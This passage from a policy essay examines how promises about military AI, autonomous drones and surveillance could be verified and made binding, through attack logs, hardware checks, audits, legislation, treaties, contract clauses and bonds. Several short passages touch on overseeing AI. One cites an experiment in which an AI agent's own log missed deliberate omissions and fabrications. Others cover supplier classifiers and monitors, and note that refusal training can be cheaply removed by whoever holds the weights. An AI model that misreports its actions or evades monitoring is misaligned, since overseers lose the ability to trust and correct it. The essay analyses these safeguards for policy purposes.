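Altmann suggests that the state could hand over the file months later, when the enemy could no longer use it, and that inspectors could choose which attacks to inspect at random or in response to a complaint. The state would still have to reveal to outsiders its camera images, some of its tactics and the identities of the people who ordered the attack. Anyone who stole the inspectors' database would also learn from its time stamps when and how often the state had attacked, although Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief would get only gibberish.

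A matching hash proves that nobody has altered a file, but not that the state recorded every attack. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about software logs and cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A sealed log kept by the AI agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The weapon's glass box is partly independent in this way because it can detect the firing itself. But a drone the state never registered would have no glass box, and inspectors might learn of it only by finding wreckage from an attack for which they held no code.

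The files also can't show how carefully the operator thought. An operator who approves every target the software suggests, one every few seconds, would leave a complete record of human commands. Altmann acknowledges that researchers have not yet systematically studied how states might cheat.

### Chips, data centres and voluntary proof

Another approach would build the check into the drone's hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and provides verifiable information about how the chip is working. A state might use it to prove that a drone needs a human's approval to attack. Aarne and Petrie call this military use quite speculative. The state could stop providing proof at any time, or swap in an unrestricted chip when a war began. Other states would also need to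 check how the processor connects to the rest of the drone without learning too much about the drone itself.

Much of the recent work on verifying AI agreements, including *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), concerns large data centres. This work is of limited help with a drone whose targeting software runs on a computer that fits in one hand. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could check compliance without exposing state or company secrets. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative cautions that a method suitable for road traffic data may be impractical for state secrets.

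A state can also offer proof that it is keeping its word without waiting for a treaty. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, calls this "demonstrative verification" and has developed the idea for nuclear weapons and space. A government could apply it to drones by publishing records of past attacks, though it would be tempted to publish only records that make it look good.

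| Method | What it could show | What the state would expose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the software | Whether this version can attack by itself | Much of how the weapon works | The state can load another version |
| Examining wreckage | Hardware and perhaps code | Whatever the finder can extract | Encryption and self-destruction |
| Sealed attack records | Whether a person gave the command | Times at first, then images, tactics and identities | Unregistered weapons and careless approval |
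| Secure processors | Whether the drone needs approval | Some of the drone's design | The state can replace the chip |
| Voluntary proof | Whatever the state chooses to publish | Whatever the state chooses to publish | Selective disclosure |

Governments often don't want inspections, even when inspections are technically possible. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) studied 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand inspections of one another, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, no member had done so as of 2025.

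### Who can see a search

Surveillance is easier to check when an agency searches a central database, because the computer can record who searched, when and for what. Section 702 requires agencies to keep a record of each term they use to search for an American. Justice Department lawyers and inspectors general can examine these records, and the FISA court and the congressional intelligence committees receive reports based on them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can also investigate when it has enough members. The American who was searched for can't see the records, and usually learns of the surveillance only if prosecutors use the results in court.

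These records are better for proving a breach than for proving compliance. As *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* explains, one genuine record of a forbidden act can be enough to show a breach if the auditor also has a complete list of what was allowed. But an agency's own records can't show that it did nothing beyond what they record, even if nobody has tampered with them. Auditors missed the FBI's filter until 2024 for this reason.

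The use of purchased data is harder to monitor. An agency can copy a broker's location records to its own computers and analyse them there. It usually doesn't need a judge's approval, and no statute comparable to Section 702 requires it to log each search for an American and submit the log to outside auditors. The broker knows what data it sold but may never learn whose movements the analysts looked up.

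The agency may still keep its own log, and an inspector general could ask for it. But an auditor can find missing privacy assessments, as Homeland Security's inspector general did in 2023, without knowing what analysts later did with the data. If an analyst gives the records to an AI system and asks for unusual patterns, the log may not include any American's name for an auditor to check. The AI supplier might then be the only outsider able to notice a broken assurance.

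### What a supplier can see

A supplier's ability to notice a broken assurance depends on where its model runs. OpenAI wrote that running the Pentagon's system in the cloud, behind OpenAI's own classifiers, would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". This setup helps OpenAI notice violations because it controls the software that requests pass through.

But a classifier has access only to the request and the answer, not to what officials do next. Suppose an officer asks the model to rank 40 vehicles by military importance. OpenAI might see the list without knowing whether a person reviewed it before the military launched a missile at the first vehicle. Similarly, a table of phone locations may not show whether the phones belong to Americans or whether the Pentagon bought the data. Even if OpenAI's security-cleared staff recognized a breach, they generally couldn't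 reveal classified details publicly. They could tell OpenAI's management, which would have to decide whether to confront a customer it wanted to keep.

Anthropic could see much less when Claude ran on partners' systems for national security users. In her August order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin found that Anthropic's limits were "purely contractual". The company couldn't enforce them technically, see the Pentagon's requests or directly observe how it used Claude. The government version of Claude included a monitor that gave each request a risk score, but the monitor couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't read the scores. Any evidence of a breach might therefore have been available only to the Pentagon or its partners.

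This lack of access helped Anthropic in court, but it also meant that the company had to rely on others to tell it about a breach. The Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic had questioned a military operation arose from a remark that an Anthropic executive made to another Pentagon software vendor. Emil Michael's memo then listed that questioning among its reasons for calling Anthropic a security risk. Other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask how the military uses their products.

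A supplier knows least about how its product is used when the product runs on a device in the field. A drone with no connection sends no data back, and the supplier may not even know who owns it. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not on sale in Russia but was available through resale markets. A company may learn how someone used its product only after an investigator examines the wreckage.

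### How breaches have come out

The table sorts 13 cases in which a government, agency, company or customer acted against a public assurance or an official rule on weapons or surveillance. It leaves out promises that the speaker openly withdrew, and disputed cases such as the Ukrainian test.

| How the breach came out | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Journalism | CIA files on war protesters; wiretaps under President Bush; facial recognition in New Orleans, in 2020 and again in 2025; Israeli surveillance on Microsoft's cloud | 5 |
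| Audit | The FBI's improper searches; its first filter; Homeland Security's purchases of location data | 3 |
| Leak or defection | The NSA's phone records; Soviet biological weapons | 2 |
| Court | A tax agent's unapproved recordings of Caceres; the search tools the FISA court objected to in 2026 | 2 |
| Speaker's own disclosure | Axon's plan for Taser drones, announced without consulting its ethics board | 1 |

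The categories overlap. Newspapers published Edward Snowden's documents, and the reporters who exposed the wiretaps and the use of Microsoft's cloud relied on inside sources. The public also learned of the FISA court's objection from the press, and it isn't clear who first told the court about the tools. Even so, insiders and reporters uncovered more than half of these breaches. All three audits took place in American agencies, where government lawyers or inspectors had a right to see the records. A defector revealed the only secret weapons programme in the table, and treaty inspectors discovered none of the breaches.

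We can't calculate *q* from the tally, because nobody knows how many breaches have stayed secret. *q* would be 1 if these 13 were the only breaches, but 0.1 if there had been 130 in total. In the earlier worked example, 0.1 is low enough for the opportunist to promise and then break its word.

A broken assurance may also come to light only after the official responsible has left. Richard Helms had already left the CIA when its domestic spying was exposed. Suppose a secret programme has a 15% chance of exposure each year. The chance of exposure within ten years is about 80%, but an official who plans to leave in three years has only a 39% chance of still being in office when it happens.

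## Which assurances could be made binding, and how?

Discovering a broken promise achieves little if nobody can act on it, and a speaker that fears discovery can often withdraw the promise first. A promise is more binding if someone else can enforce it and the speaker can't cancel it alone. The table compares the main ways to arrange this.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it, and how fast | What the speaker gives up |
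|---|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | Congress, prosecutors, occasionally courts | Congress, usually with the president, in months or years | The forbidden use, even in an emergency nobody foresaw |
| Treaty | Other members | The government, often after six to twelve months' notice | The use, even against states that never joined |
| Government contract | The supplier | The government, by ending the contract at any time | Some freedom in using one supplier's system |
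| Company charter | Shareholders | The board and shareholders, in weeks or months | Some customers |
| Settlement or agreement with a state | A state attorney general or a court | Both sides or a court, unless it expires first | Some customers or some control of the company |
| Bond | Whoever holds the money | Nobody, until the return date | Use of the money in the meantime |
| Model without the forbidden ability | Nobody needs to | Anyone who can retrain it, perhaps in days | Harmless uses of the same ability |

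### What Congress already requires

A defense secretary can rewrite a directive alone, but changing a statute takes both houses of Congress and normally the president. So far, Congress has mostly used statutes to keep itself informed about autonomous weapons. The defense act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act added a requirement for yearly reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved or deployed. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the senior review, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

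These laws make someone in Congress more likely to learn of a change, but none of them prevents one. The notice about a new directive can arrive a month after the new rules take effect. Requiring notice 90 days beforehand would be much more useful, because the committees could object before the rules took effect.

The Institute for Law & AI counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act, many meant to speed up adoption. The act also required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the most advanced AI. Patell and Guest thought such a committee could publicly reaffirm that the United States would not use this technology for a first strike, though such a statement would again depend on who ran the Pentagon.

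In the 2025 act, Congress declared that AI "should" not compromise human control of nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy, so an official who ignored it would face no penalty.

Congress can forbid the Pentagon to spend money on a particular use of AI, but the ban still depends on someone being willing to enforce it. The Antideficiency Act makes it a crime for officials to knowingly spend money without authority. In 2014 the Obama administration moved five Taliban detainees out of Guantánamo Bay without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that a spending law required. Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon had broken both laws, but nobody was prosecuted. A spending ban gives auditors something definite to check, but the Justice Department still decides whether to prosecute officials of its own government.

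### What the bills of 2026 would add

The draft defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would turn the review in Directive 3000.09 into law, so no defense secretary could abolish it alone. The text comes largely from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but Liang reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the main draft. A provision from Senator Mark Kelly is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

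The draft has two weak points. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, despite added requirements for supervision and shutdown, would still let commanders exercise that judgment well before an attack. It also relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check the weapons, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft would forbid AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons but would let it help choose targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning that use too, in a separate bill.

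The same draft would permit the new command for robotic weapons, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Congress would therefore write the limits into law while also making the weapons easier to field.

Other proposals have made less progress. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the Senate sent it to committee the same day. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee added a requirement for guidelines on AI that recommends targets or helps plan attacks. The requirement would cover the planning software that usually escapes senior review. But the Pentagon would write the guidelines itself and could later rewrite them.

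Surveillance has received less attention. Liang notes that the Senate committee's text protects Americans from domestic surveillance less specifically than rival Democratic bills would. An amendment that Representative Valerie Foushee proposed in June, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), lists AI tracking, profiling and "predictive analytics" among the risks of military AI, but listing them doesn't prohibit their use. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* criticizes Congress for failing to address the growing number of surveillance and targeting tools that the military rents by subscription. The House's 2024 bill against buying Americans' location data would have done more than any of these measures to close the gap that AI makes most dangerous.

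Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) shows that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence act, while the Senate's had passed only in committee. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put strong limits into the final act. The text for the last stage, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Its chapter on research and testing covers autonomy in uncrewed ships and plans for drone units, but has no heading that matches the Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons. Those rules may still be in another chapter, since earlier acts put the provisions on waivers and nuclear control outside the research and testing chapter.

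### Treaty talks after November

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. Its protocols restrict weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

A United Nations-mandated expert group spent 2024 to 2026 working out the elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", as its mandate put it. Its chair told a United Nations meeting that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The agreed text defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This is progress because a ban would need such a definition.

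The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked it for binding rules with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of such rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led them.

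The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law was enough and raised procedural objections, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Euronews named only Russia in its headline the day before the talks ended, *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026).

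Under the members' compromise, the experts will draft an agreement in 2027 and 2028, and only then will governments decide whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts now have a text to write and a deadline, but the governments that blocked a binding treaty in 2026 can block it again in 2028.

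Support is wider in the UN General Assembly, where 163 states backed the 2026 resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The resolution is not binding, but the Assembly decides by vote, so a majority could start treaty negotiations there without American or Russian consent. It did something similar in 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty in March and the Assembly adopted the treaty within days by 154 votes to 3.

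### A treaty without the major powers

Hiebert argues in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that middle-sized powers should agree on a code of conduct now and preserve it until the military powers see its value. The 2008 treaty against cluster munitions gives this some support. The United States never joined, but the treaty helped make the weapons disreputable, and in 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making them, citing falling orders and the political climate. The effect was limited, though, since the United States sent cluster munitions from its old stocks to Ukraine in 2023.

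The argument against such a treaty is that it would mostly bind countries with little to give up. Horowitz, whom Hiebert quotes, warned after the A Coruña summit that UN negotiations could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. States close to Russia might also stay out, since five of them have decided to leave the mine treaty. And if the governments that most want a treaty moved to a separate forum, the United States and Russia would face less pressure in the existing one.

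A treaty joined only by willing states would make those states' assurances more credible, and it could stop their companies from exporting parts for these weapons. It would provide almost no evidence of how the United States or Russia would act if they stayed out. A weaker agreement that both had joined might do more to make their assurances credible, provided it was binding and clear.

Leaving a treaty is slower than revising a directive. A state that wants to leave one of the convention's protocols must give a year's notice, and if it is fighting a war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over. This rule would protect an assurance when war raises *B*, the gain from the forbidden use. American law adds limited protection, because presidents claim the power to withdraw from treaties on their own. In 2020 the first Trump administration announced that it would leave the Open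 Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over members' territory. A statute required it to give Congress 120 days' notice first, but the administration ignored the requirement and argued that it was unconstitutional.

### A clause that would bind the Pentagon

A supplier can ask for limits without waiting for Congress or a treaty. OpenAI's published terms leave gaps around intention, later changes of policy and remedies. A clause that filled them might run roughly like this:

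1. "Tracking" means using the system to identify, locate, follow or profile Americans, by name or by pattern, from any data, including purchased data, and whatever the purpose of the search. An "autonomous strike" is an attack on people in which no person approved the particular target.
2. The Department will not use the system or its output for an autonomous strike, or for tracking without a court order that names the person. These limits apply even where the law permits the use.
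3. Any law, order or directive named here means the text in force on 1 January 2027, attached to this contract. A later text applies only if it is stricter.
4. The system records every request in a log that its users cannot alter. Each quarter, a security-cleared auditor acceptable to both sides examines the log and related operational records. The auditor reports the number of breaches to the supplier, the inspector general and the congressional defence and intelligence committees.
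5. The Department gives the supplier and those committees 180 days' notice before changing or waiving a limit. The supplier may publish the fact that it has received a notice.
6. If the auditor confirms a breach, the Department pays the supplier a fixed sum. The supplier may also switch off the functions used for tracking after 72 hours' notice. It may not switch off any function that supports a military operation under way.
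7. If a later law or order overrides a limit, the Department pays the same sum and the supplier may leave.

Under this wording, an analyst's search that returned 300 Americans who had visited an embassy would count as tracking, even if the analyst was looking for foreign spies. A workable version would need an exception for emergencies such as kidnappings, with a judge reviewing the search afterwards.

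The sixth term responds to the Pentagon's worry about needing a supplier's permission during an attack. The supplier would have no part in the decision to fire and could only claim payment afterwards. The drawback is that an autonomous strike could go ahead in breach of the contract, and the public might learn of it only if someone on a committee spoke up.

A supplier would struggle to get these terms while Hegseth's order for "any lawful use" language is in force, because the second term contradicts it. Suppliers asking together would have a better chance, although competitors that coordinate their terms could face an antitrust claim.

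### What the government can't sign away

Even a well-drafted clause is subject to special rules that protect the government when it makes contracts. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government as a contractor isn't liable when a general public measure stops it from performing. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a merchant bought silk from the army, and the price of silk fell while a government railway embargo delayed the shipment. He got no compensation because the embargo applied to everyone's silk and did not target his contract.

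*United States v. Winstar* (1996) shows the limit of this protection. During a banking crisis in the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones. In return, the regulators let the healthy banks count goodwill, an accounting asset, towards the capital they had to hold. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989, and regulators soon seized some of the banks for having too little capital. Seven of the nine justices held that the government had to pay for breaking its contracts, though they disagreed about some of the reasons.

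The main opinion read the contracts as a promise to cover the banks' losses if the rules changed, not as a promise that Congress would never change them. A court would accept the second kind of promise only if the contract stated it in unmistakable terms. The opinion also refused to treat the 1989 law as a sovereign act, because a large part of the law's purpose was to release the government from its own contracts.

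An AI supplier should therefore ask for a right to payment if the rules change, as in the seventh term. If the Pentagon issued an order to escape one company's limits, the case would resemble *Winstar*. If Congress required every AI company to serve the armed forces without restrictions, the government would have a stronger defence, so the contract should expressly put that risk on the government. In either case, a judge would be unlikely to order the Pentagon to stop using the system. The usual remedy is money, paid to the supplier and not to the people the Pentagon tracked.

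The government can also end almost any contract for its own convenience. It then pays for work already done and some related costs, but not for the supplier's expected profits. A contractual limit therefore lasts only as long as the Pentagon wants that supplier, and a supplier that refuses can lose all its future business.

Secrecy can defeat a claim. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Pentagon had cancelled a stealth aircraft, and it and the contractors blamed each other for the delays. The Supreme Court held that because the contractors' defence depended on state secrets, neither side could recover money from the other on those claims. A dispute about a classified AI system could end the same way. The auditor in the fourth term matters because reports to Congress don't depend on whether a judge can hear the evidence.

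### Promises written into a company

A company can restrict itself through its charter, its founding document. Delaware, the legal home of many American AI companies, lets a charter forbid particular kinds of business. If a company's charter ruled out supplying systems for tracking citizens without a warrant, any shareholder could ask a court to stop such a sale. Changing the charter normally requires approval from the board and the holders of a majority of the shares, though the charter can set a higher threshold. It can also require consent from the holders of a separate class of shares, and the company could give those shares to an independent foundation.

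None of the leading AI companies appears to have done this for military or police work. Several, including Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm, are instead public benefit corporations, a looser arrangement in which directors must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose stated in the charter. The purpose is usually as broad as benefiting humanity, and a board could sincerely believe that arming a democracy serves it. Members of the public can't sue over how directors strike this balance, but shareholders in a listed company can if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, so many investors could bring a case. However, courts defer heavily to directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it.

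A public official can obtain a lasting commitment from a company that needs approval for something valuable. In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI to reorganize after it accepted conditions. Its nonprofit foundation keeps the power to appoint the commercial arm's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance. These conditions don't mention weapons or surveillance.

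A court settlement can be more specific. Clearview AI built a face-search tool from billions of photographs collected online, and the American Civil Liberties Union sued it under an Illinois law on biometric data. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to sell access to most private businesses nationwide, and not to serve police in Illinois for five years. It could still supply federal agencies and police in other states. These limits came from a law that let private parties sue and exposed the company to large damages, and few states have such a law.

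A federal order could override many of these commitments. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and that act shields companies from damages when they break other obligations to comply with an order. Nobody has tested whether the act could force a company to retrain a model or remove its safeguards.

### A year's warning

The easiest improvement would be a fixed notice period. A company could promise in its customer contracts to publish any loosening of its limits on military or surveillance use twelve months before it takes effect. A customer could then sue if the company failed to give this notice, and a regulator would have a precise statement to compare with the company's conduct.

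A notice period only slightly reduces the gain from a sudden reversal. In the small model, the restrained speaker whose *B* had risen to 25 got 10 by keeping its promise and 20 by withdrawing at once, after a penalty *W* of 5. Suppose these gains build up evenly over five years and the speaker must keep its promise for the first year. It then gets a fifth of *V* (2) and four-fifths of *B* (20). Subtracting the same penalty leaves 17, which is still more than 10, so it withdraws.

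A year's notice is valuable mainly because it gives staff time to organize, customers time to find another supplier and legislators time to hold hearings before the company earns anything from the change. If these responses raise *W* above 12, the speaker does better to keep its promise. A notice period also slows the company down, and it might lose a contract that a rival could sign immediately.

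### Money held as security

A bond could raise the penalty directly. A supplier would deposit money with a trustee and forfeit it if an auditor proved a breach. The size of the bond needed depends on the detection probability, *q*. In the small model, the audience cost *C* is 40 and deterring a false promise takes an expected penalty of 10. If *q* is 0.1, the total penalty must be 100, so the bond must be 60. To make the promise last after *B* rises to 25, the bond must be 210. If *q* is 0.5, a bond of 10 is enough for both purposes.

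The smaller bond is also safer for an honest speaker. With a total penalty of 250, the restrained speaker would rather promise nothing if its chance of wrongly losing the money exceeded 2.8%. With a total of 50, that threshold rises to 14%. Spending money on better auditing would therefore do more good than adding it to the bond.

For governments, Patell and Guest identify three further problems with escrow. The first is when to return the assets, because an aggressive state could behave well only until it got them back. They suggest escrowing an asset that its owner can keep using. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in another country and run them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment.

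The second problem is the amount, since a sum large enough to still matter to a state with very powerful AI may be politically impossible to deposit. In a footnote, Patell and Guest wonder about depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The third problem is that a state strong enough to overpower its rivals might take the assets back by force. The holder could reduce that risk by destroying them as soon as an attack began, so the state would have to strike two targets at once.

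Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to any of this today, and they aren't sure it should. The idea is more practical for companies, because a supplier can post a bond with an ordinary bank and, unlike a state, can't use an army to take it back.

### Leaving the ability out

The surest promise would be one the speaker could not break. Developers can make such promises about narrow functions. For example, a company can sell police cameras without face-matching software, and adding it later would take deliberate work that colleagues might notice.

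Assurances about general models are much harder to make binding. A model uses the same skill to find a smuggler's ship in a million position reports as to find a protester's phone, so removing that skill would ruin the product for legitimate work. Developers can instead train a model to refuse certain requests, but Patell and Guest note that anyone who holds the model's weights can cheaply undo such training. Refusals are therefore more reliable when the supplier runs the model on its own computers than when a customer holds a copy.

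In 1987, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons whose sensors and software would let them fire only in response to aggression. Nobody yet knows how to turn "aggression" into conditions that a machine can judge reliably. The nearest existing device is the electronic lock on nuclear weapons, which stops an individual from using one without authorization but doesn't restrain the government that holds the codes. A lock that required human approval for each drone strike would have the same weakness. A more drastic proposal would automatically destroy or lock important American assets if the United States struck first, but a false alarm could be disastrous.

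Under the September ruling against Anthropic, a supplier that makes its promise technically harder to break also gives the Pentagon a reason to exclude it, unless the full D.C. Circuit changes that ruling.

### What if rivals don't bind themselves?

Many officials would object that all of these instruments restrict only one side. If the United States bans a weapon by law and Russia doesn't, American soldiers may face it without having it. This objection is serious for some autonomous weapons. A drone that needs a person's approval to strike can fail when the enemy jams its radio, and both armies in Ukraine have strong reasons to remove that weakness. A country that required approval for every strike by law would give up the ability to strike when its drones are jammed, and a rival might respond by jamming more.

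Patell and Guest answer a similar complaint, that reassuring rivals is an undue concession. They argue that the United States would restrain itself for its own benefit, because a preventive war started by a strong rival would probably do Americans great harm even if they had a good chance of winning. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning. Their argument is persuasive for weapons that could make a rival fear for its survival, but it doesn't help much with a short-range attack drone, which wouldn't scare a rival into starting a preventive war.

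For weapons of that kind, a government could make its promise conditional. Many states that joined the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons reserved the right to retaliate with them if an enemy used them first. Congress could similarly forbid autonomous weapons that target people until the president certified, with published evidence, that a rival was using them against American or allied forces. The public would then know when the limit ended and could examine the reason. A president might exaggerate the evidence, so the law could also require a vote in Congress within 60 days. Russia's drone strike in Zaporizhzhia suggests that such a condition might soon be met.

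By refusing all limits, the United States also gives China and Russia little reason to accept any. Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University whom Hiebert quotes, warned that rewarding the first company to cross an ethical line "starts a race to the bottom", which he expected to spread to rival countries. He offered no measurement of the effect, and China and Russia had their own programmes long before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

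The objection that binding rules give rivals an advantage is weakest when a promise covers a government's own citizens. China's army gains nothing if American agencies need a warrant to track an American's phone. Such a rule might slow the search for a foreign spy, but judges can approve urgent searches quickly, and the agencies could still watch foreigners abroad. A country can also safely adopt, on its own, a binding rule that only a human may decide to launch nuclear weapons, since the rule protects it from a launch ordered by its own computers. Congress could pass both rules without waiting for any other government.
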